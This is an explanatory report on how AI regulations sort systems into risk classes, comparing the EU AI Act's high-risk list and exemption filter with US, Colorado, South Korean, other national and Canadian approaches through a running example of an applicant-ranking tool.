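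Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. The rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to new copies of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the unchanged tool to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

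### Classifying the applicant-ranking tool

The public agency's tool is an AI system because it infers scores from CVs and past hiring decisions. It does not involve a banned practice, though the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace might well apply if the provider added a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews. The tool is not part of a lift, a toy or any other product under Annex I.

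This case falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission classes the ranking tool on which the case is based as high-risk. Recruiters may override the tool, but its scores are a main input to their decision.

This result avoids the problem that arose under the OECD framework, which rated the tool as having no autonomy because the official could ignore its ranking. Under point 4(a), a system need only appreciably influence the decision. The provider could not use the Article 6(3) filter because the tool profiles applicants.

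Article 50 probably adds little, because the tool does not converse with applicants. The provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 if the tool was already on the market and its design had not changed significantly. The provider could carry out the conformity assessment itself, since among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may currently need an outside body to do this.

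Whether software falls under point 4(a) depends heavily on who controls it. Suppose another company sells applicants a program that compares their CVs with vacancies and ranks the jobs that suit them best. The matching may be technically similar, but the draft places this program outside the list because the applicant uses it and the employer never sees the result. Similar software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies to show a jobseeker.

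### Are fixed lists risk-based?

This procedure did not measure how risky the agency's tool was. The tool would have been classified as high-risk with 50 applicants or 50,000, and with or without evidence of bias. The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects to this kind of regulation. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the Act, which lawmakers present as risk-based, departs from that approach in important respects.

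A fixed list can include systems that do little harm and leave out systems that do a lot. A café that uses software to rank six applicants for a summer job has a high-risk system under point 4(a) of Annex III. The annex covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not home insurance, so software that overcharges people in poor districts for home insurance would not be high-risk. Nor does the annex cover a system that assesses a company's owner for a company loan, because the European Commission regards the company as the main beneficiary. The owner could still lose their livelihood if the loan is wrongly refused.

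CCIA's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) used Ebers's analysis to warn of overregulation, legal uncertainty and unjustified costs. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in lighter duties. Ebers looks at how guidelines, delegated acts and technical standards could bring the Act closer to actual risk, and how laws for particular sectors could complement it, neither of which requires abandoning the Act.

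Others think that sorting by risk protects people too little. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi argue that the AI Act undermines its protection of human rights by moving away from what they describe as the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Under that regulation, a person can ask for a copy of their personal data whether or not the company's use of it is dangerous. But most protections in the AI Act depend on the system's class, so an omission from Annex III can leave people without them. A more accurate measure of risk would reduce this problem but not answer the objection, since some people would still be affected by systems below the cut-off.

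It is also hard to check whether the lists follow risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's original impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. The classes depend on lawmakers' abstract judgement about which kinds of use are dangerous. Without a method, nobody can show that pricing health insurance is riskier than pricing home insurance, and the Commission has no clear standard for comparing a new use with those already in Annex III.

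The case for lists is mainly practical. A provider knows what it is selling long before it knows how often the product will harm someone, so it can find out the product's class early and cheaply. A small company does not need to estimate the probability of discrimination to learn that its CV-ranking software is high-risk. The class is also the same in every EU country. And a provider that can't choose how to measure risk has fewer opportunities for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

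The claim of legal certainty holds better for typical cases than for borderline ones. The draft guidance on Annex III alone is nearly 150 pages long, and it relies on tests such as whether a system "appreciably influences" a decision or "materially" affects who gets a job. Lawmakers had to rewrite the definition of a safety component before the rules that depend on it began to apply. Providers of unusual products may therefore still need legal advice.

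Still, the objection overlooks that outsiders can see a list's mistakes. Anyone can read Annex III, notice that home insurance is missing and campaign for its inclusion. If each insurer calculated its own risk score instead, the same mistake could go unnoticed in hundreds of private files. That seems a good reason to begin with a list, provided that lawmakers keep it up to date and harmless systems can be exempted.

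## Exemptions and borderline cases in the European rules

Annex III lists recruitment, so it covers even a program that emails applicants to confirm that their applications have arrived. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider declare a listed system not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions. This filter applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so the provider of a safety component in a lift cannot rely on it.

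The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 give the most detailed account of the filter. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026. The public consultation was due to end on 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, so the details could still change. The law firm Freshfields expects the guidelines to shape what companies and authorities do even though they are not binding (*EU AI Act Unpacked #32*, 2026).

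### The four conditions

A system has to meet only one of the conditions. The table adapts examples from the draft.

| Condition | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Checks an official's decision and offers a substantially different one |
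| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Reports unusual results among completed benefits checks | Works out criteria from past decisions and proposes a new decision |
| Preparatory task | Shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide a particular claim |

Narrow procedural tasks include changing the format of data and sorting items into predefined categories. Scoring or ranking items is not a narrow procedural task, because it involves judging their value. A program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but a version that chooses the required qualifications itself is high-risk, because those requirements help decide who can get the job.

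A system that improves finished human work may refine the result but not replace it. The European Commission adds that the improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected, which makes corrections hard to classify. If an official miscalculates a family's benefit by €40 a month, a program that flags the figure as inconsistent with the file seems to qualify for the exemption, because the official still has to work out the answer. A program that inserts the right figure probably does not, even if the family gains from the correction.

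Systems that detect patterns in decisions can have more influence. They may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, and a person may then change the decision because of the result. But the original assessment must be complete, and the system may not propose a new one. Whoever reviews the case must also re-examine the evidence, not just the discrepancy the system found.

Preparatory tasks take place before the assessment and supply only general material for it. The Commission would exempt software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It calls the software's task a narrow procedural one but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. That may be a mistake, though the Commission accepts in the draft that some systems meet both conditions. It is harder to decide when a search becomes a ranking. If the database puts the "best matches" first and recruiters read only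 the first page, the search has much the same effect as the applicant-ranking tool.

### No separate test of risk

Article 6(3) begins by exempting listed systems that do not pose "a significant risk of harm". The European Commission considers the four conditions for this exemption exhaustive, with no separate assessment of whether the risk is significant. In its view, a provider therefore cannot qualify just by showing that its system is safe.

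Some providers with harmless products cannot claim the exemption. The café that ranks six applicants for a summer job cannot use it, because ranking does not meet any of the conditions. A system that does meet a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. The Commission would allow the exemption for software that detects incomplete visa forms and starts their return to the applicant. If the software wrongly flagged forms from people with unusual names, those people would wait longer for a decision, but the provider could claim the exemption without estimating how often this happens.

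The Commission also limits the conditions by asking authorities to interpret them narrowly and to consider whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision, meaning that it affects the decision's substance. A provider therefore cannot rely on a harmless-sounding label such as "document sorting" if the sorting sways the result. Influence is easier to judge from a product's design than the probability of harm is. Testing for influence also leaves less room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe, because the provider has no risk estimate to manipulate, although it can still describe the system's task in a flattering way.

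According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the Commission may add or modify conditions for exemption if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems do not pose a significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

### Profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it does so to evaluate aspects of a person.

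Customs software that uses routes and descriptions of goods to find suspicious shipments does not profile anyone, because it evaluates shipments. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either, since it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

The applicant-ranking tool meets all three parts of the definition, so the provider cannot use the filter. The tool processes CVs automatically, CVs contain personal data, and the score is a judgement about how well each applicant would suit the job.

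The tool would meet none of the four conditions anyway. Scoring people is not a narrow procedural task, no human has assessed the applicants before the tool ranks them, and the ranking evaluates particular applicants instead of supplying general information. The provider would have to remove the ranking for the tool to qualify. For example, it could sell a program that checks professional licences against an official register, reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and leaves staff to follow up any problems. The European Commission treats such a program as exempt.

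The profiling rule can also affect software that monitors decision-makers. The Commission would exempt a system that checks anonymised records of past hiring for bias, but not one that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This distinction is hard to apply to the Act's own example of an exempt system, which detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. Finding that one teacher marks far more harshly than others looks like evaluating that teacher's work.

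The rule is also blunt when applied to interview-scheduling software, which is normally exempt. If the provider adds a feature that predicts which applicants are likely to forget their interview and sends them an extra reminder, the software would probably become high-risk. The feature predicts behaviour from personal data, and that is enough to trigger the rule even though the reminder can only help the applicants. The advantage of a blunt rule is that providers cannot avoid it by claiming that their profiling is harmless.

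### Human reviewers and linked systems

Having an official at the public agency make the final choice does not lower the tool's risk class, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. If oversight were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could avoid all the other duties by fulfilling that one. Freshfields considers this one of the most significant clarifications in the draft.

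The European Commission gives the example of software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels some of them "high risk". A caseworker is supposed to review the files, but an employer with many applicants may reject those with the label before anyone opens their files, so the label determines the outcome. Human involvement supports a provider's claim to an exemption only where it shows that the system's task is minor, for instance because an official has already finished the assessment that the system checks.

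The rule that linked parts count as one system would matter if the provider of the applicant-ranking tool sold it as three programs: one that extracts qualifications from CVs, one that scores applicants and one that books interviews. The extraction program might be exempt on its own. But the scoring program uses its output, so the Commission would treat the two as one high-risk system. The booking program could probably remain exempt if it is separable and does not affect who gets an interview.

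The draft is inconsistent about how far this rule extends to AI agents. One paragraph applies it to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph can be read as excluding any system that is part of an agentic system from the filter. Under this broader reading, an agent that only books meeting rooms for interviews might be high-risk because it exchanges messages with other agents. The narrower reading fits better with the exemption for separable parts, and the final guidelines should specify which reading applies.

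### General-purpose systems

A general chatbot can become high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission would apply this rule particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's abilities. Most capable chatbots meet these conditions, since anyone can paste in ten CVs and ask which applicant is best. The filter would not exempt this use, because comparing applicants is profiling.

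This approach fits awkwardly with the Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside a system's intended purpose. Ranking CVs could therefore be an intended use of one chatbot and a misuse of another with the same abilities, depending on what each company wrote in its manuals and advertisements.

A deployer that gives a chatbot a new, high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must normally help the new provider by supplying technical documents, explaining known failures and giving access for testing, but it does not have to if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

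An exclusion clause therefore keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class, provided that the company's marketing is consistent with it, and removes the company's duty to help a customer who ignores it. A public agency that used the chatbot to rank applicants despite the clause could have to carry out a conformity assessment without knowing much about how the system works. That may deter careful agencies, but staff who have never read the terms of service will probably continue to paste CVs into the chatbot.

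### Self-classification, registration and correction

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the filter, and no authority has to approve the decision before the product goes on sale. It must first write an assessment, which authorities can ask to see. This duty applies from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission, the assessment should cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
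- why its use is on the Annex III list;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile people.

The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The European Union kept this requirement in the Omnibus, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the form now includes the provider's contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition for exemption that the provider relies on. Lawmakers removed the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available.

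Without the summary, someone who consults the database may learn that a company considers its recruitment software "preparatory" but not why. Removing the summary saves little work, because the provider must still explain its reasoning in the assessment. It also makes it harder for journalists, unions and rejected applicants to spot a weak argument. If the system is for use in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, its entry goes into a non-public section of the database, which they cannot see.

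The European Commission's *Article 80* page sets out what happens if an authority suspects a wrong classification:

1. The authority evaluates the system, using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline.
3. If the system is in use in other countries, it informs them and the Commission.
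4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can take further measures against the system.

A provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. An honest mistake that the provider corrects in time does not lead to a fine under this article. That is fair while the conditions remain so open to interpretation, but a doubtful claim may cost a provider nothing unless an authority investigates and can show what the provider intended.

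If a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is normally responsible, rather than a national authority. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can refer the case to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. The applicant-ranking tool would remain under a national authority because its provider used another developer's model. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the authority, so one that suspected discrimination in hiring could ask for a provider's assessment.

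### The dispute over self-exemption

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every listed use was automatically high-risk. By the 2023 negotiations, both Parliament and the Council wanted exceptions, which Amnesty International (2023) summarised. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Developers who thought their system posed no significant risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to respond.

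In September 2023, the consumer organisation BEUC and 117 other civil society groups called on lawmakers to remove the exception. BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) attributes the exception to corporate lobbying and argues that it would let a company subject to the law decide whether the law applied to it. Parliament's legal office criticised the exemptions in October. Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* reports that the leading negotiators still kept a filter. The final Act includes the four conditions and the profiling rule, and requires documentation and registration instead of advance notice to an authority.

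Critics argue that companies have an incentive to put their products in a lower risk class because it saves them money, and that the people who might be harmed would struggle to object. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone that its provider had declared it exempt.

Defenders of the filter argue that without it, trivial tools would carry the full set of duties. The provider of an interview scheduler would need a conformity assessment, human oversight and extensive technical documents for a product that finds a free hour in two calendars. More generally, industry associations supported risk-based regulation in DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), but warned that some of the proposed measures would work against the Act's own aims.

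The European Commission's examples suggest that lawmakers would have found it difficult to describe each listed use precisely enough to keep trivial tools off the list, instead of exempting them. The Commission places a program that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording outside Annex III, but puts the program that emails confirmation of receipt to applicants inside it and then exempts it. Only the provider of the email program must therefore write an assessment and register, although biased wording seems more likely to affect who applies. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, has warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application of the rules, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

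The final text addresses part of the 2023 objection. A provider cannot exempt a system merely by asserting that the risk is low, and the profiling rule keeps many of the most consequential tools in the high-risk class. But enforcement is weaker than in Parliament's version because no authority has to review a claim before the product goes on sale. Requiring advance notice for every exempt system would close that gap, but authorities would spend much of their time on trivial systems such as calendar software, and many countries have been slow to set up authorities. Putting the summary of grounds back into the public database would take far fewer resources. Its effect would depend on how often providers use the filter and whether anyone reads the entries.

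## Sorting by the decision affected: the United States, South Korea and other countries

Under the EU rules, influence on a decision matters mainly when a provider claims that a listed system is too minor to be high-risk. US federal policy makes influence the main test. A system is high-impact AI if its output has enough influence on a decision that matters to someone, so two agencies can classify the same software differently if they rely on it to different degrees.

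### The "principal basis" test

The test comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, issued in April 2025. OMB is the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, and the memorandum covers the agencies' own use of AI rather than products on the private market. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a significant, binding, material or legal effect on any of the following:

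- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes;
- access to critical government services;
- health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

A use is high-impact only if it meets both conditions. A program that chooses which office printers to replace may make the decision alone, but nobody's rights or safety depend on it. A program that summarises disability claims contributes to decisions that matter a great deal, but it is high-impact only if officials base those decisions largely on its summaries.

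OMB gives no figure for how much an output must influence a decision to be "a principal basis" for it, though the wording suggests that a decision can have more than one. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

OMB recognises that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, or when the people involved do not know how far the AI influenced them. Its high-impact class is narrower, so an agency can use AI in a way that OMB considers risky without having any of the high-impact duties.

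### Presumed cases, waivers and pilots

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include traffic control, medical diagnosis, predicting crime, assessing asylum seekers, detecting benefit fraud and screening people for federal jobs. An official who concludes that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

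The presumption applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, but whether the AI does so is half of what the agency is trying to establish. Read literally, this wording lets an agency avoid both the presumption and the documentation by denying that its AI is a principal basis. The safer reading is that the category alone triggers the documentation requirement, since otherwise the list would have very little effect.

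For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. A chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. A use with a waiver stays in the high-impact class, but a finding that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision removes the use from the class and ends all these duties. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

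The policy that M-25-21 replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had separate classes for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, M-25-21's single class simplifies agencies' assessments and narrows the focus to systems with significant consequences. An agency no longer has to decide, for example, whether face recognition at a checkpoint threatens rights, safety or both. But the single label gives less information about the type of harm, which affects what safeguards are useful. An appeal can help someone refused a loan, but not someone injured by a delivery robot. OMB deals with this by requiring some practices only "when appropriate", leaving each agency to work out which ones fit.

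### What agencies report

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows agencies to report some common commercial tools together but requires them to list every high-impact use individually.

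The news site FedScoop found substantial variation in what agencies disclose as high-impact. Some variation is expected, since NASA, which reported 425 uses, makes fewer decisions about individuals than an immigration agency does. But each agency also interprets "principal basis" for itself. An agency may list few high-impact uses because its AI is mostly harmless or because it reads the phrase narrowly, and readers can't tell which from the totals. Classifying a use as high-impact also doesn't guarantee that the agency will complete the required assessments. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several agencies within the Justice Department had not completed theirs, though they said the work was in progress.

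### Officials who nearly always agree

The most detailed account of "principal basis" is in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which explains how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, would apply the test to hiring. OPM wants agencies to adopt AI and hire faster, so it has some reason to prefer that few uses be classified as high-impact. OPM's guidance does not override OMB's memorandum, and each agency remains responsible for its own classifications.

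Under OPM's test, whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what actually justifies that decision. If an official examines the application, judges it against the requirements and would have reached the same result without the AI, the output is generally not a principal basis. If officials approve outputs without checking the record, or give written reasons that merely repeat the AI's, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

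This deals with plain rubber-stamping, but it works less well for an official who opens every file and still follows the score 96 times out of 100. The score may be good and the official may have reached the same view independently, or the official may have seen a score of 91 and then found reasons in the CV to agree with it. The written record would be much the same in either case.

An agency could measure how much a tool's scores influence officials by having them judge one sample of applications without seeing the scores and a similar sample with them. Suppose they agree with the tool 75 percent of the time in the first sample and 96 percent in the second. The scores would then appear to change about one decision in five. OPM calls for sampling to check whether the outputs are accurate, but not to check how much they influence people. Its model form would have agencies reconsider a classification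 if an audit shows that human review is not working as documented, so the results of such an experiment could lead to a reclassification.

The class can also change when the software doesn't. An official who reads each application carefully when a vacancy attracts 30 applicants may rely on the software's ranking when the next one attracts 900. A provider cannot tell a customer in advance which class the product will be in, because that depends on how the customer's staff use it. The EU avoids this problem by not letting human review lower a system's class.

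### The ranking tool at a federal agency

If the agency in the running example were a US federal agency, its applicant-ranking tool would be presumed high-impact because it screens people for federal employment. But according to OPM, ranking tools are typically not high-impact if officials can trace each score to the criteria adopted for the job and to the applicant's own answers. Officials must also review the applications and use them to justify their decisions.

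The tool fails on both counts. It learned from past hiring decisions, so a score may reflect patterns that nobody adopted as criteria. Many low-scoring applications go unread, so the score is the only basis for rejecting those applicants. The tool is therefore high-impact, and the agency would have to follow OMB's minimum practices or obtain waivers.

The provider could try to change this by rebuilding the tool to award points under a published plan, with each point linked to a line in the CV. The agency would still need officials to review the applications. At ten minutes each, 5,000 applications would take about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. An agency that bought the tool to save this time might be tempted to rely on summaries. OPM's guidance is unclear about how far the agency could do this. It refers to the whole application package, but also lets officials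 check how a score arose "in summary form".

### Colorado's two tests

Colorado applied a similar idea to private companies. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the state's 2024 AI Act classed AI systems as high-risk if they were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about access to jobs, housing, medical care, financial services and other listed services. Under the Act, a factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it helped make the decision and it could change the outcome.

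This standard is much easier to meet than "principal basis". Suppose a landlord accepts tenants who score at least 60 out of 100, with up to 80 points from staff and up to 20 from an AI system. An applicant with 50 points from staff needs 10 more from the AI, so the AI's output can alter the outcome and is a substantial factor, even though few people would call its share a principal basis.

Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, recounts failed attempts to amend it in 2025. Its start date moved from February to June 2026, and it drew industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado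 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The new law drops the high-risk class. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework* reports that the technology materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and, for example, ranks, scores or recommends. The state's attorney general can clarify key definitions.

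Lawyers describe the law as narrower, and its duties are narrower, centring on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them (Byte Back, 2026). The influence test does not look much narrower. The landlord's system would probably still meet it, and so would the applicant-ranking tool if a private employer in Colorado used it. Naming ranking and scoring also makes the test easier to apply. Anyone can see from a product that it ranks people, but finding out how much an official depends on the ranking takes an investigation. People will still argue about what "more than minimal" means, but fewer of those arguments are likely to depend on what a recruiter was thinking.

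### South Korea's high-impact areas

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which contains the detailed rules, took effect on 22 January 2026. In the English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), high-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in certain areas. The Act names ten:

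- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- health services;
- medical devices;
- nuclear safety;
- biometric data in criminal investigations;
- assessments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as those for jobs and loans;
- transport;
- public bodies' decisions that affect the public;
- the assessment of school pupils.

The government can add areas by decree. The rule combines two kinds of entries. Those for energy and water cover areas where a system might operate, as in a list of uses, while those for jobs, loans and public services describe decisions. The definition does not specify how much an output must count toward a decision.

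Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by a Korean law firm, explains that once a system falls in a listed area, the assessor must judge whether its risk is significant, given the rights at stake and how much the system increases the danger to them. The decree's criteria include the severity and frequency of the risk. The guidelines add the system's positive effects and its "social acceptability". Social acceptability seems a doubtful criterion for assigning a class, because a system can be popular with most people and still do serious harm to a few. The Ministry of Science and ICT adopted revised guidelines on 29 January 2026, a week after the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

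In South Korea, a company must classify its own system before deployment. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which normally answers within 30 days and can extend this once by another 30. The ministry's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, guidance on the duties of high-impact AI companies, confirms that asking is optional. The procedure gives a cautious company more certainty than the EU filter, under which a provider may learn of its mistake only after the product is on sale. It does little about a company that is sure of an incorrect classification, since it has no reason to ask.

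Companies must tell users that a product relies on high-impact AI, manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the maximum fine for failing to notify users or disobeying a corrective order is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* reports that the government has put off enforcing fines for at least a year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critique of the draft decree, calls the law's regulatory functions largely symbolic, and the size and timing of the penalties support that view.

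South Korea also has a dispute over human involvement. Bizhankook describes one camp that would limit the class to AI that makes final decisions without human intervention, as in fully self-driving cars, and another that would include every algorithm that could infringe fundamental rights. The first view fits the Act poorly because the Act, like EU law, requires human supervision of AI in the class.

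The applicant-ranking tool would probably be high-impact in South Korea because job assessments are on the list, the agency assesses about 5,000 applicants a year, and a low score can keep someone from getting a job. The entry for public bodies' decisions fits less well because its examples concern public services rather than hiring. The software company would count as the developer of a high-impact system even though another company trained the underlying model. Under the ministry's guidance, whoever builds a general-purpose model into such a system is its developer.

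Applicants might still not hear about the tool. The guidance defines a user as someone who receives the AI product or service, which here appears to be the agency. If so, the software company could fulfil its duty of notice by telling the agency. Applicants would count as "affected persons", who can request an explanation of the result where this is technically and reasonably feasible, but they would first need to know that the agency had used the tool. The law also requires public bodies to prioritise products that have undergone an impact assessment, which may put more pressure on the software company than the fines do.

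### Vietnam, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom

Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 with effect from March 2026, relies less on how much an output influences a decision. It has three classes. High-risk systems could cause significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, and all other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, in the version the Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, is closer to the EU model. It would ban uses with excessive risk and regulate a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment, so it would cover the applicant-ranking tool.

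Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI has no risk classes. The United Kingdom has none in statute either and relies mainly on existing regulators, but its data protection law includes a test based on the decision affected. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people get extra safeguards, including the right to contest the result, when an organisation makes a significant decision about them with "no meaningful human involvement". The safeguards therefore depend on what counts as meaningful involvement. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on everyone below a score of 40 probably isn't meaningfully involved, whereas one who reads each application before rejecting it clearly is.

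## Scoring a questionnaire: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Under tests such as "principal basis" and "meaningful human involvement", officials must judge how much influence is too much. Canada's federal government tries to rely less on judgement by having each department complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about its system and add up points for the answers. The total places the system in one of four impact levels, and the duties increase with the level.

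The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments, much as OMB does in the United States. An early argument for the assessment was that the public did not trust government AI. Corriveau's *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* cited a 2018 poll in which only 28 percent of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as those on who can immigrate.

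The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The type of technology does not matter, so a hand-written formula for ranking applicants would be covered if it helped decide who gets a federal job, even though it probably falls outside the EU AI Act. The directive does not cover systems in test environments.

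### Who fills it in, and when

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page recommends a team that knows the service, the data, the business process and the system's design. The team must consult the department's lawyers and should consult its privacy office.

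The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still change the plans, and again before launch, to check that the answers match what the developers built. The department then publishes the final results on the Open Government Portal. It must review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The department therefore scores its own system, as a provider does under the EU AI Act, but, unlike the provider, it publishes its answers and reasons.

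### Questions and points

The current version has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions.

| Section | Questions | Maximum points | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Intense public scrutiny of the project |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether the algorithm is hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as hiring |
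| Impact | 20 | 52 | How long the effects could last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information |
| **All risk sections** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Talks with the people most affected |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 65 | A way to challenge the decision |
| **All mitigation sections** | **41** | **75** | |

The formula has four steps:

1. Add the points from the risk sections to get the raw impact score.
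2. Add the points from the mitigation sections to get the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum (60 of 75 points), deduct 15 percent from the raw impact score. Otherwise, deduct nothing. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169 and look up the percentage: 0 to 25 is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III and 76 to 100 is Level IV.

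Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 90. If its mitigation score is 50, it keeps all 90 points, which is 53.3 percent of 169 and puts it in Level III. If its mitigation score is 65, its current score is 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45.3 percent, which puts it in Level II. A mitigation score just below the cut-off earns no partial credit. The bands also have small gaps between them, so the level for a score of 43, or 25.4 percent, depends on rounding.

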